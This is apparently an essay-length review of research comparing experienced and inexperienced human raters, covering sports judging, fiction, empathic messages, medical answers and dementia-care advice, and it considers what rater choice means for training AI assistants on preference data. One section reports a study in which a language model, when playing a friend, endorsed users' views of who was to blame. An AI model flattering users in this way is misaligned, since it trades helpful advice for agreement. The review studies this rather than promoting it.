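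The kind of experience that matters most also varies between sports. Pizzera and Raab surveyed 370 officials in football, handball, ice hockey and trampoline. Officiating experience best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline, though years as an athlete also helped predict it in the last two. In football, years spent watching predicted performance better than years spent refereeing. This seems to conflict with the finding about fans in wheelchairs, but the survey covered people who were already referees, and it measured their performance partly by written exams and observers' reports. Remembering the rules well would help in an exam whether or not it helped on the pitch.

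Hirosawa, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data*, asked three figure skating judges and three competitive skaters to score 30 double-axel jumps from a world championship, on a scale from −5 to 5. Both groups missed the official score by about a point on average, with no significant difference between them. But everyone in the study had passed the skating test that includes the double axel, so it can't show whether having done the jump helps people judge it. With only six people, the study was also unlikely to detect a difference between the groups.

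Hirosawa and colleagues found that both groups were less accurate on the second half of the videos, which featured the higher-ranked skaters. They suspect that the skaters' reputations influenced the scores. If they are right, raters who had all done the jump still shared a bias based on reputation, which is irrelevant to the jump.

#### What doing might teach a judge

Most of these studies compared people who already differed, so it is hard to know whether doing the task caused the better judgement. There is some experimental evidence that it can. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) describes an experiment in which blindfolded people learned an awkward way of moving their arms as they walked. Afterwards they were better at recognising that movement by sight, although they had never seen themselves do it. Those who had learned it well improved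 more.

A study that trained football players in this way had a less clear result. Over six weeks, one group practised faking fouls, another group watched them and a third did neither. All three then judged clips of doubtful fouls. Pizzera reports that the players who had practised were no better immediately after training but were more accurate in a later test. Yet the conclusion of the same review cites the study as evidence that practising faking fouls did not improve perception. The delayed effect would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

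Raab and Araújo disagree about why having performed a movement helps a judge assess it. Raab favours the account that watching the movement activates the judge's own stored experience of making it, which helps her predict and assess what she sees. On Araújo's account, practice has taught the judge which features of the performance matter, and she notices them directly, without using a stored copy of the movement.

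The dispute affects how much of this research applies to written answers. If the benefit comes from the body's response to a visible movement, most of it should disappear when a rater reads text. If it comes from knowing what to notice, a good part of it could remain. The agency worker didn't need to see anyone being washed to notice that Answer B leaves out heating the room. But a general rater could perhaps spot that gap too if someone told her to check for heating.

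A gymnastics judge also has a published code that lists faults and deductions, and most of the evidence above is about how accurately people apply such rules in a few seconds. A rater can reread an answer as often as she likes, but she has no agreed code for what counts as a good bath.

### Harsher judgement from people who coped

Having been through something can distort judgement as well as inform it. Across five studies, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (*Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, 2015) found that people who had endured a distressing experience were harder on someone who failed to endure a similar one than people without that experience were.

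Researchers recruited 54 people at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. They randomly assigned some to answer questions before their plunge and others to answer within a week after it. Everyone read about Pat, who joins a team, waits in the cold in his swimming trunks, decides he can't face the plunge and goes home. The researchers measured how much compassion and contempt people felt for him, and those who had already plunged judged him more harshly. The groups differed in more than experience, since the first was in a waiting room about to jump and the second had gone home to get warm.

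Another study randomly assigned people to different stages of a tiring exam and asked them about someone who did badly on it. Random assignment gives better evidence of cause, and the researchers designed the study partly to rule out the possibility that people who had finished knew more about the exam. A further study traced the harshness to hindsight. People who had come through an ordeal saw it as easier to overcome because they remembered that it was hard but could no longer feel how hard, and they knew that they had got through it.

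People who had endured an ordeal judged those who failed to endure it more harshly than inexperienced people did, but judged those who succeeded more favourably. People still in the middle of the ordeal were less harsh on failure than those who had finished it. People whom Ruttan and colleagues asked to predict the results expected those who had been through the ordeal to be the most forgiving.

Plenty of earlier research supports that expectation. Ruttan and colleagues cite a study in which people who had had acne when younger felt more sympathy for a teenager with acne than people who had not. *People who have experienced more adversity show more compassion* (Jarrett, 2016) describes more recent work in the journal *Emotion* that linked greater adversity to greater compassion. Ruttan and colleagues see no contradiction with their own findings, because the earlier studies mostly concerned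 people who were going through an ordeal rather than people who had given up. The drawing experiment also seems to conflict with their findings, since trying the task made judges kinder, but most of those judges had just done badly, whereas the plungers had succeeded.

Some of this could easily affect ratings of care advice. The daughter in the shower example writes that every attempt ends in shouting. A former carer who bathed her own father for six years and got through it may read this as failure, feel that the daughter needs to be firmer, and choose the schedule. Someone caring for a parent now may be more inclined to let the shower go. A developer who recruited "experienced carers" without asking when they had cared for someone would mix the two groups.

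However, the studies measured feelings about a person and willingness to help, whereas a rater compares advice. A former carer can be impatient with the daughter and still know that the washcloth works. The research also doesn't show that the experienced people were wrong. Some ordeals are more bearable than they look from outside, and a former carer may know that.

### Learning the talk without doing the task

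A rater who has never done a task may still have spent years among people who do it. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades following physicists in their search for gravitational waves, says such a person can acquire "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to carry it out. He contrasts it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work.

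Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with a version of the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed as a test for machines. A judge who belongs to some group puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to, and tries to work out from the answers which is which. Colour-blind people were good at passing as people with ordinary colour vision. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, were much worse at passing as people who have it. Collins attributes the difference to immersion. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, while hardly anyone grows up surrounded by people with perfect pitch.

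In one test, Collins and a working physicist each answered technical questions about gravitational waves. Most of the physicists who compared the two sets of answers could not tell which were Collins's.

These experiments are the closest in form to a preference comparison of any outside AI, because a knowledgeable person reads two written answers and chooses between them. They suggest that people may be able to judge advice about a task without having done it. Someone who has run a telephone helpline for carers for ten years might rate the shower answers very well without having bathed anybody. The perfect-pitch result is a reason not to extend this to general raters, who have usually had no such immersion in the task.

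The judges in the imitation game were also looking for the real member of the group rather than judging what works, so an answer could convince them without being good advice. If physicists can't reliably detect a fluent outsider in their own field, experienced carers may sometimes fail to detect one too. A language model has learned about bathing entirely from what people have written, so its answers may sound like an experienced carer's even where they leave out something that matters in the bathroom.

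### Patients, the public and whose values count

Health economists have argued for decades about a similar choice of judges. To compare treatments for different illnesses, they give each state of health a value, usually with 1 for full health and 0 for dead. In one method, the time trade-off, people say how many years of healthy life they would consider as good as ten years with a condition. Someone who answers seven values the condition at 0.7. Multiplying that value by the years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, which health systems use to decide what to pay for.

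Researchers can ask either patients with a condition or members of the public who have only read a description of it to rate how good life with that condition is. Patients often give the higher rating, though the gap varies with the condition and the method and sometimes disappears. This seems to be partly because people adapt. Someone imagining life on dialysis thinks about the machine and what they would have to give up, and overlooks the ordinary parts of life, such as meals and time with grandchildren, that patients still have after years of treatment.

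The gap between patients' and the public's values looks systematic, but it isn't obvious which group is mistaken. Patients know what the condition is like, but they may have lowered their expectations or forgotten what good health felt like, and an outsider might reasonably say that they have still lost something. People who favour using public values add that the public pays for the treatment, that anyone might fall ill, and that patients may have an interest in the result. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on what the health service should fund, uses values from the public. Sweden's agency for medicines and dental benefits has preferred values from people who live with the condition.

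Giving more weight to people who have experienced a condition can also work against them. Suppose the public values a year with the condition at 0.5 of a healthy year, and patients value it at 0.7. For each year of life, a cure adds 0.5 quality-adjusted years by the public's figure but only 0.3 by the patients' figure, so a health system that used the patients' figure would rank the cure lower.

The lesson applies only partly to AI ratings, because the economists need the size of each value and a rater only has to rank the answers. Patients and the public could disagree by 0.2 about every condition and still agree on which of two is worse. The gap would change a preference comparison if the two answers favored different things, such as an easier life for the carer in one and more independence for the father in the other.

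The valuation dispute also mixes two of the purposes that Coyne distinguishes. Patients have evidence about what life with a condition is like that the public lacks, but the public may have the right to decide how a society should divide its money even where it knows less. In the shower case, the daughter can report how a bad morning affects the rest of the day, but she has never had somebody undress her against her will. Recruiting carers would not provide that experience, and many people with advanced dementia could not complete a rating task.

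## Experiments that gave the same AI answers to trained and untrained raters

Since 2025, several teams have asked trained and untrained people to judge the same pieces of writing, most of it by AI. This is much closer to a rater's job than scoring a gymnastics vault or watching someone juggle. The largest of these experiments is about fiction, and its expert judges write fiction themselves, so it comes closest to comparing people who have done the task with people who haven't.

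### Fiction judged by people who write it

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same brief, which contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

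The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage and hid which was which. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the pairs, though no writer judged their own work. In some comparisons, the judges chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. They made 10,920 judgements in all, including those on a second set of AI passages described below.

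The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human passage. The odds of a choice are the number of times readers made it divided by the number of times they didn't. A ratio below 1 means readers chose the human passage more often, and a ratio above 1 means the reverse. For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among the writers and 1.82 among the general readers.

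The odds ratio of 0.13 means that the writers chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time, not 13 percent. At that rate, the odds are 0.36 for the AI passage and 2.77 for the human passage, and 0.36 divided by 2.77 is 0.13. By the same arithmetic, the general readers chose the AI passage about 57 percent of the time. On style, the writers again preferred the human passages, while the general readers had no clear preference.

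Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the writers' choices put the average AI passage about 1 point below the human one, while the general readers' choices put it about 0.3 points above. A developer who replaced one group with the other would therefore train the assistant's prose in the opposite direction. Collecting more votes from general readers would only make the developer more confident in the direction those readers favored.

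The general readers also hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa for quality was 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers. Still, their 57 percent lean across 2,850 votes is far too large to be chance. They seem to have had mostly individual tastes and a weak shared one, so the random and systematic differences described earlier can occur in the same group. Whether either kind of difference counts as error depends on what the passages were for.

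Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons judges gave. This second study had 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges, and appears to use the same writers and passages as the first, so it isn't an independent replication. The lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The experts gave longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often pointed to particular images, sentences or features of the narrator's voice.

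One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences. This was a reasonable opinion about which passage was better to read, but it was wrong as a judgement of how well the passage imitated Wallace, and someone who knew his books would not have made that mistake.

Part of the difference may also come from effort. The writers earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while the general readers in the first study earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. But a general reader who passed these checks could still have read much less carefully than a writer whose friends had written some of the passages.

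### What the writers had been detecting

The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. The same two groups then compared the passages these models wrote with the human ones.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI given a brief only | 27% | 57% |
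| Style, AI given a brief only | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, AI fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Style, AI fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 80% |

After fine-tuning, the writers switched to favouring the AI passages. In the second study, which took a majority vote on each pair, the gap between the groups on quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no statistically significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but that comparison covered only 90 pairs. The first study had many more general readers, so it could still detect that they favoured the AI passages by a wider margin than the writers did.

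The writers had apparently been reacting to something that fine-tuning removed. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the original AI passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the original pairs, writers were less likely to choose a passage the higher its Pangram score. This link was much weaker for the general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between the score and the writers' choices, and adding two other measures of style raised this to about 25 percent. Most of what put the writers off is therefore still unidentified.

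The writers may have noticed real weaknesses in the prose, which fine-tuning then fixed. They may also have learned to recognise the habits of chatbots and marked passages down for sounding like one. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this if the style reveals the source. Under either explanation, the preference would disappear once the habits did, so the reversal doesn't show which is right. Testing the writers on human passages with the same clichés might help distinguish the two.

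The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had preferred AI text, which left several of them shaken. One had expected to be better at spotting AI writing. Another admitted looking mainly for readability, the quality the lay judges said they valued. So the writers were not always applying the standards they would have named if asked.

How well general readers can stand in for writers as raters depends on which faults the model has at the time. When the AI passages had faults that the writers noticed and the general readers didn't, the two groups had opposite preferences. Once those faults were gone, both groups preferred the AI. A developer who measures the gap between the groups on one model therefore can't assume it will be the same on the next.

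### Skill or taste

The writers' preference for human prose doesn't show that the human prose was better. They had written it themselves, and although nobody judged their own passages, they had trained in similar programmes and may have recognised and rewarded what those programmes teach. The same difficulty arose with gymnastics judges, whose accuracy researchers measured against other members of the same profession. The general readers are probably more like the people who buy novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in the *New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages 54 percent of the time.

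Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that expert and ordinary readers value different things, and that neither group is simply making mistakes. They collected 101 readers' ratings of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion, then built a statistical model for each reader to see which features mattered most to that person. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story.

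That is a plausible account of the fiction experiment, but the lay readers and experts in these five collections rated different stories. Business students rated short film synopses, for instance, while critics and authors compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. Some of the difference between the clusters could therefore be due to the stories themselves. The fiction experiment avoids this problem because both groups read the same pairs.

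Neither study shows how the experts came by their tastes. People who care about narrative voice are more likely to apply to an MFA programme, the programme chooses among them, and its students then spend years writing, reading and criticising each other's drafts. Any of these could explain the gap. A keen reader with the same education might have the same tastes without ever having written fiction. To find out, researchers would need at least a group of experienced critics who don't write fiction, and preferably some novices randomly assigned to spend a few months writing it.

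### Empathy and the people who receive it

Advice about caring for a parent usually has to address the person's distress as well as their question. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowd workers and language models judged emotional support in 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another tried to support them. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the study is relevant to how people judge support in general but provides no direct evidence about chatbots.

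The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They answered 21 questions from four schemes for assessing empathy, including whether a message would make its recipient feel understood and whether the writer had turned the conversation towards themselves. Crowd workers had answered the same questions, usually with one to four people per conversation but sometimes as many as eleven.

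The experts agreed with each other moderately well, with a median kappa of 0.58. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.60, while the crowd workers agreed with them less, at 0.33. The model had an advantage because its instructions included three conversations that the experts had already scored. But the crowd workers in one of the four collections had an hour of training and still did not match the experts, and averaging several crowd workers' scores did not bring them to the experts' level either.

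The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues call this empathy inflation and suggest that crowd workers gave people credit for meaning well. Inflation alone would not affect a choice between two answers, because it would raise both scores equally. But such a shift lowers the version of kappa used in the study, so the crowd's kappa of 0.33 probably understates how well they would choose between two messages.

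Experts and crowd workers also disagreed about what some messages conveyed, not only about how generously to rate them. The experts read the message "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissing the other person's feelings. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought it validated those feelings, one thought it showed understanding and one thought it encouraged the person to say more. In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in that way. Part of this difference would come from conversations that had more crowd workers than experts, and so more chances for one odd reading.

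In one of the four collections, the people who had described their problems also said how the replies made them feel. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Most of the questions asked how the recipient would feel, which the recipient ought to know best, so by this measure the crowd judged better than the experts. The researchers warn that the recipients may have been generous out of politeness, as the crowd was, which would make their ratings similar even if neither group was perceptive. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the experts' scores as the correct answers. The experts may have been better at recognising good technique but worse at predicting how a message would make the recipient feel.

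### Agreement that sounds like support

A message can also feel good and be unhelpful. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to reply to almost 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no particular role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's view of what had happened or who was to blame.

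Suppose the daughter writes that her father refuses to wash in order to punish her. Telling her how exhausting this must be counts as soothing. Suggesting that the running water might frighten him counts as reframing, and agreeing that he is being spiteful counts as endorsing. The model soothed more when it played the friend or the therapist than when it had no role. It endorsed more and reframed less as the friend, and did the opposite as the therapist.

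The researchers showed some of these replies to 94 American adults, who did not know what role the model had been playing. The adults rated the replies almost equally helpful across roles, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. They also marked which behaviours each reply contained, and two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme did the same for 60 of the replies. In 18 of the 30 cases where both trained raters marked a form of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters marked it too. The lay raters rarely marked endorsement where neither trained rater had.

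Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings of helpfulness miss something important. That seems right, but their evidence that clinical training reveals it is fairly weak. Eighteen out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 42 to 75 percent. The clinically trained raters also agreed with each other about endorsement at a kappa of only 0.40, and the lay raters' average scores agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41. Averaging makes the second figure higher than it would be for individuals, but the comparison still suggests that endorsement is hard for everybody to judge. Training made a clearer difference on the other two behaviours. The trained raters agreed with each other at 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, while the lay raters agreed with them at 0.53 and 0.51.

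The researchers also never asked the clinically trained raters which reply was better. These raters might well have preferred the therapist's, but endorsement can be the right response when someone really has been treated unfairly. The researchers did not follow anyone over time to see which replies helped.

Preference comparisons from people like these 94 adults would contain little information about endorsement, so they would not teach a reward model to favour or avoid it. An assistant that had picked up the habit earlier in training would probably keep it. This problem differs from the shared taste in the fiction experiment because the general raters here were nearly neutral, rather than leaning towards the questionable answer, although the replies differed in a way the researchers thought important.

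### Raters who give advice for a living

The fiction writers' dislike of AI prose doesn't seem to be typical of practitioners. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people who said they worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling, personal training or human resources. They read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and rated four replies to each post without knowing their source. Two replies were by Reddit users, one with the most votes and one at the 90th percentile for votes, and the other two were by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters ranked both AI replies above both human ones, even though they were fairly good at guessing which replies were AI.

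The researchers call these raters experts but concede that they may not technically be. The raters helped people for a living, but they may never have struggled with self-discipline or taken such advice themselves. Because no group of general raters judged the same replies, the study can't show whether the raters' jobs affected their ratings.

Reddit votes allow a rough comparison between forum users and professional advisers. The advisers scored the comment with the most votes above the 90th-percentile comment on every measure, so on average the two groups ranked these comments in the same order. Many Reddit voters joined the forum because they have the problem under discussion, so they are not general raters and may have had more lived experience of it than the advisers did.

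In a second experiment, a language model revised some of the first experiment's replies. In one version it looked for weaknesses itself, and in another it followed the suggestions that the first group of raters had made when asked for one thing to change. A new group of 49 people with similar jobs then ranked all the versions. The human comments that the model had revised on its own ranked highest, and those it had revised according to the raters' suggestions ranked lowest.

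Oddly, people disliked changes that others in the same line of work had requested, and length is a likely reason. The human comments grew to an average of 317 words when the model revised them by itself, while those that followed the raters' suggestions averaged only 120. If length explains the ranking, professional advice-givers share the preference for long answers that Lambert lists among raters' habits, so hiring them would not remove that preference from the data.

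The wording of the question also affected the rankings. When the same 49 people ranked the replies by how much they would help over several months, the human comments that the model had revised by itself lost first place to revised versions of GPT-4o's own replies. A developer could change the data by asking the same raters to think further ahead.

### Medical answers

Experts should have a clearer advantage in medicine, because some medical answers are plainly wrong. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 AI answers to health questions from Reddit, 30 each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw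 little difference between them.

The researchers did not ask the laypeople to tell good medical advice from bad, so the results don't show that they couldn't. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy each answer seemed and how easy it was to understand and act on. Three answers can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to read. The groups were also very small, and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old.

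The laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when the physicians considered them more accurate. But they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A developer who used only the physicians' ratings might therefore end up with thorough answers that patients can't follow.

Physicians also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether the same 50 AI answers dealt appropriately with uncertainty. One approved 52 percent and the other 70 percent, with a kappa of 0.47, so a developer who hired only one of them would get noticeably different data depending on which. Four language models that judged the same answers were all more lenient than the stricter clinician. These results are a reason for caution about the empathy and emotional-support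 studies, where language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Whether a model can replace an expert rater may depend on the subject and on the expert.

### From different ratings to different models

None of these experiments reports training one model on the experts' choices and another on the general raters' choices, then comparing the two. Until someone does, we can only infer how the raters' expertise affects a finished assistant.

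The theory gives some idea of how large the effect of training could be. In the fiction experiment, general readers chose the kind of passage they favoured 57 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 points in the reward model's scores. If the constraint that keeps the assistant close to its earlier version is as strong as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, training on that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of passage by about twenty. Real training would probably have a smaller effect, because the reward model also learns from comparisons about many other things, so its scores would reflect this difference less cleanly.

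*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes 155,577 human preference comparisons and creates a second version of the data in which a language model chose the winners. The two versions agree on 68 percent of the pairs. Researchers could adapt this design to run the missing experiment by using comparisons about care and replacing the language model with a group of experienced carers. The study includes a set of comparisons named "Expert", but the name refers to how sophisticated the users' requests were, not to who judged the answers.

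*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) takes the case against untrained raters further by arguing that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the highest-quality human ratings can improve them. If so, a developer might gain little from general raters, whatever kind of mistakes they make. But judging whether a model outperforms a person requires a standard for the right answer. A sum or a drug dose usually has one. The empathic messages had two possible standards, the experts' scores and the recipients' feelings, which would have produced different winners.

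Comparing two models trained on different people's choices would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which model was better. In fiction, the writers and the general readers might each prefer the model trained on their own choices. Practical advice would be easier to compare, because researchers could give each model's advice to families and record how often the father gets washed, how upset he is and how long his daughter can keep doing it.

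## Caregiving and household tasks

People looking after a relative with dementia go to online forums with questions like the one about the shower, and several teams have used such questions to test AI answers. Their studies come closer than the work on fiction or medicine to tasks that people learn by doing them at home. But they are less useful for comparing raters, because each team usually asked only one kind of person to judge a given set of replies.

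### What general raters liked in replies to carers

For *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 questions from carers on Reddit and ALZConnected, an Alzheimer's Association forum. They had three small language models answer the questions in four roles, following instructions that clinicians had reviewed. As Inform, the model explained what might be happening and why. As Coach, it said how urgent the problem was and gave one immediate step and a few more for the next two days. As Relate, it wrote like a fellow carer, naming the carer's feelings and offering reassurance. As Listen, it repeated back what the carer had said and asked one open question, without giving advice. The models also wrote one version with no role and one that summarised reference material about dementia.

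The researchers then recruited 125 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read at least six questions, each with a reply, and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing which role the model had been playing. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, checked replies against a list of yes-or-no questions about risk that researchers had developed with advice from clinicians. The list covers inattention to the carer, inaccurate information, stigma, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. A risk score of 0.1 means GPT-5-nano flagged about a tenth of the listed problems.

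| Role | Overall rating | Helpful | Understands emotions | Risk, GPT-4o-mini | Risk, Llama | Risk, MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.69 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.244 |
| Inform | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.92 | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Relate | 3.59 | 3.08 | 3.96 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Listen | 3.10 | 2.66 | 3.53 | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.274 |
| No role | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.60 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.152 |

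The risk scores in the table are for questions that sought both information and emotional support, the commonest kind.

Goel and colleagues conclude that raters often find directive and informative replies more helpful and trustworthy, even though these replies carry more risk. This conclusion fits the Coach role much better than the Inform role. Across four kinds of question and three models, Coach replies had a higher risk score than replies with no role in nine of twelve comparisons, while Inform replies had a lower one in eight.

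Listen was the least popular role, but it was not always the safest. On the questions in the table, it had the lowest risk score of the four roles for Llama and the highest for MedGemma. The raters' dislike of Listen therefore matched the risk scores for MedGemma but not for Llama.

The clearest conflict between risk scores and ratings is in the comparison of Coach and Relate. Coach had the higher risk score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but raters gave it the higher overall rating. A randomly chosen Coach rating would be higher than a randomly chosen Relate rating nearly 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That preference is about as strong as general readers' preference for AI prose in the fiction experiment, which training could enlarge considerably.

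However, the overall rating is the average of the seven qualities, including whether the reply offers something to act on and whether it provides useful information. The instructions for Listen ruled out advice, and those for Relate asked for understanding and reassurance, so raters who gave these replies low marks on those two qualities were answering correctly. Without those two qualities, Relate averages 3.78 and Coach 3.74, which reverses their order.

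Listen also got the lowest marks for understanding emotions and for emotional support, which is harder to explain this way. Counsellors use reflective listening deliberately, and good evidence supports it. Goel and colleagues suggest that people may expect something different from a chatbot than from a counsellor.

The researchers warn that their raters were not recruited as carers, and that people without caregiving experience may judge such replies differently. They also collected no information about the raters' experience, so some of the 125 may have cared for someone. It isn't clear that carers would have liked Coach less. Someone whose mother has just left the house at three in the morning might want one clear instruction even more than a stranger would. The risk scores don't settle the question either, because they came from a language model that counted problems without weighing their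 severity.

### A shared error with a right answer

A correct answer makes it easier to tell whether inexperienced people lean the same way. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) recruited 27 people, mostly young adults, none of whom had cared for anyone with dementia. The participants read transcripts of people describing a drawing of a domestic scene, a common test of thinking and language, and guessed whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia. The researchers had a clinical diagnosis for every speaker. Ten participants judged each of the 514 transcripts, and the majority vote became the group's answer.

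Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.28, and the majority tended to judge people with dementia to be healthy. Taking ten votes did not remove this tendency, which is consistent with a systematic error. When the researchers asked participants what had influenced them, the cues they described did not match the pattern of their decisions. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices might therefore get sincere but wrong explanations.

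These people were judging speech rather than advice, and they had only a transcript. The three language models in the study also missed cases of dementia, so the error may be partly due to how little a transcript reveals. The researchers deliberately left out carers and clinicians, whom they expected to judge differently, so the study did not test whether experience helps. But the result makes it more plausible that a rater who doesn't recognise confusion in a carer's account of her father would prefer an answer that advises her to reason with him.

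### When users and reviewers disagreed

In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe Carebot, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after a relative, partner or friend. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 9,500 invented conversations between a carer and a supportive companion. Another model, GLM 5.2, wrote these conversations using real interviews with young carers as examples.

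Before any users tried Carebot, reviewers compared its replies with the original model's. The paper calls them well-being experts but also describes the review as the research team's own. The reviewers did not know which model wrote each reply. They clearly preferred the fine-tuned model, describing its replies as warmer and less formulaic, and the original's as good but generic.

Two language models also compared replies to 54 passages from the interviews. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only when it was the same both times. GLM 5.2 preferred Carebot in 39 of the 46 pairs it decided (85 percent), but it had written the training conversations, so it was partly judging its own style. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose each model's reply 14 times and gave inconsistent verdicts on the other 26 pairs, mostly because it tended to pick whichever reply came first.

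The researchers then had 90 people aged 17 to 24, mostly university students in India, chat with a model about topics they chose. Half used Carebot and half used the original model.

| | Original model | Carebot |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall rating (1 to 10) | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Too practical | 13% | 49% |
| Too emotional | 47% | 22% |
| Balance about right | 40% | 29% |
| Too short or lacking depth | 20% | 40% |

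The users rated the two models almost equally overall, but they had different complaints. The difference in how many found the model too practical was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences in the table could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. The reviewers had praised Carebot's warmth, but its users were more likely than the other model's users to want more emotional support.

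An overall rating or a simple choice between the models would have hidden this difference. If half the users want more sympathy and half want more advice, a reward model that doesn't account for who is asking may score the two kinds of reply equally. A developer would do better to find out which kind each user wants, and Garg and colleagues suggest that Carebot could begin by asking whether the person wants advice or wants to be heard.

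The study can't show that experts misjudged what carers need. About seven in ten users of the original model reported caring for someone, compared with about half of Carebot's users, so around 35 of the 90 users may not have been carers. The researchers assigned people to a model by time slot instead of at random, and Carebot's group was younger and contained more students. The difference in balance remained large after they adjusted for some differences between the groups, but no adjustment can fully make up for the lack of random assignment.

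The reviewers and users also did different tasks. The reviewers compared two single replies to somebody else's message, while each user had a whole conversation about their own concerns and saw only one model. A short practical reply can seem pleasantly direct beside a long generic one, but become tiresome by the fifth turn. Garg and colleagues cite earlier studies with a similar split, in which clinicians who read patients' questions rated chatbots as more empathetic than physicians, whereas people who took part in conversations rated chatbots as less empathetic than human partners. The crowd workers' empathy ratings were likewise closer to the recipients' feelings than the experts' ratings were, so an expert's opinion of a supportive message may be a poor guide to how it feels to receive one.

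One user's report shows a more concrete advantage of being in the situation. The user said that when they mentioned suicidal thoughts, the original model gave them helplines in the United States and Canada. A rater in Ohio might well have marked that reply as complete, because it responded to the crisis and gave numbers to call. The researchers couldn't confirm the report because they hadn't stored the conversations, and their earlier checks hadn't covered whether the model gave local helplines.

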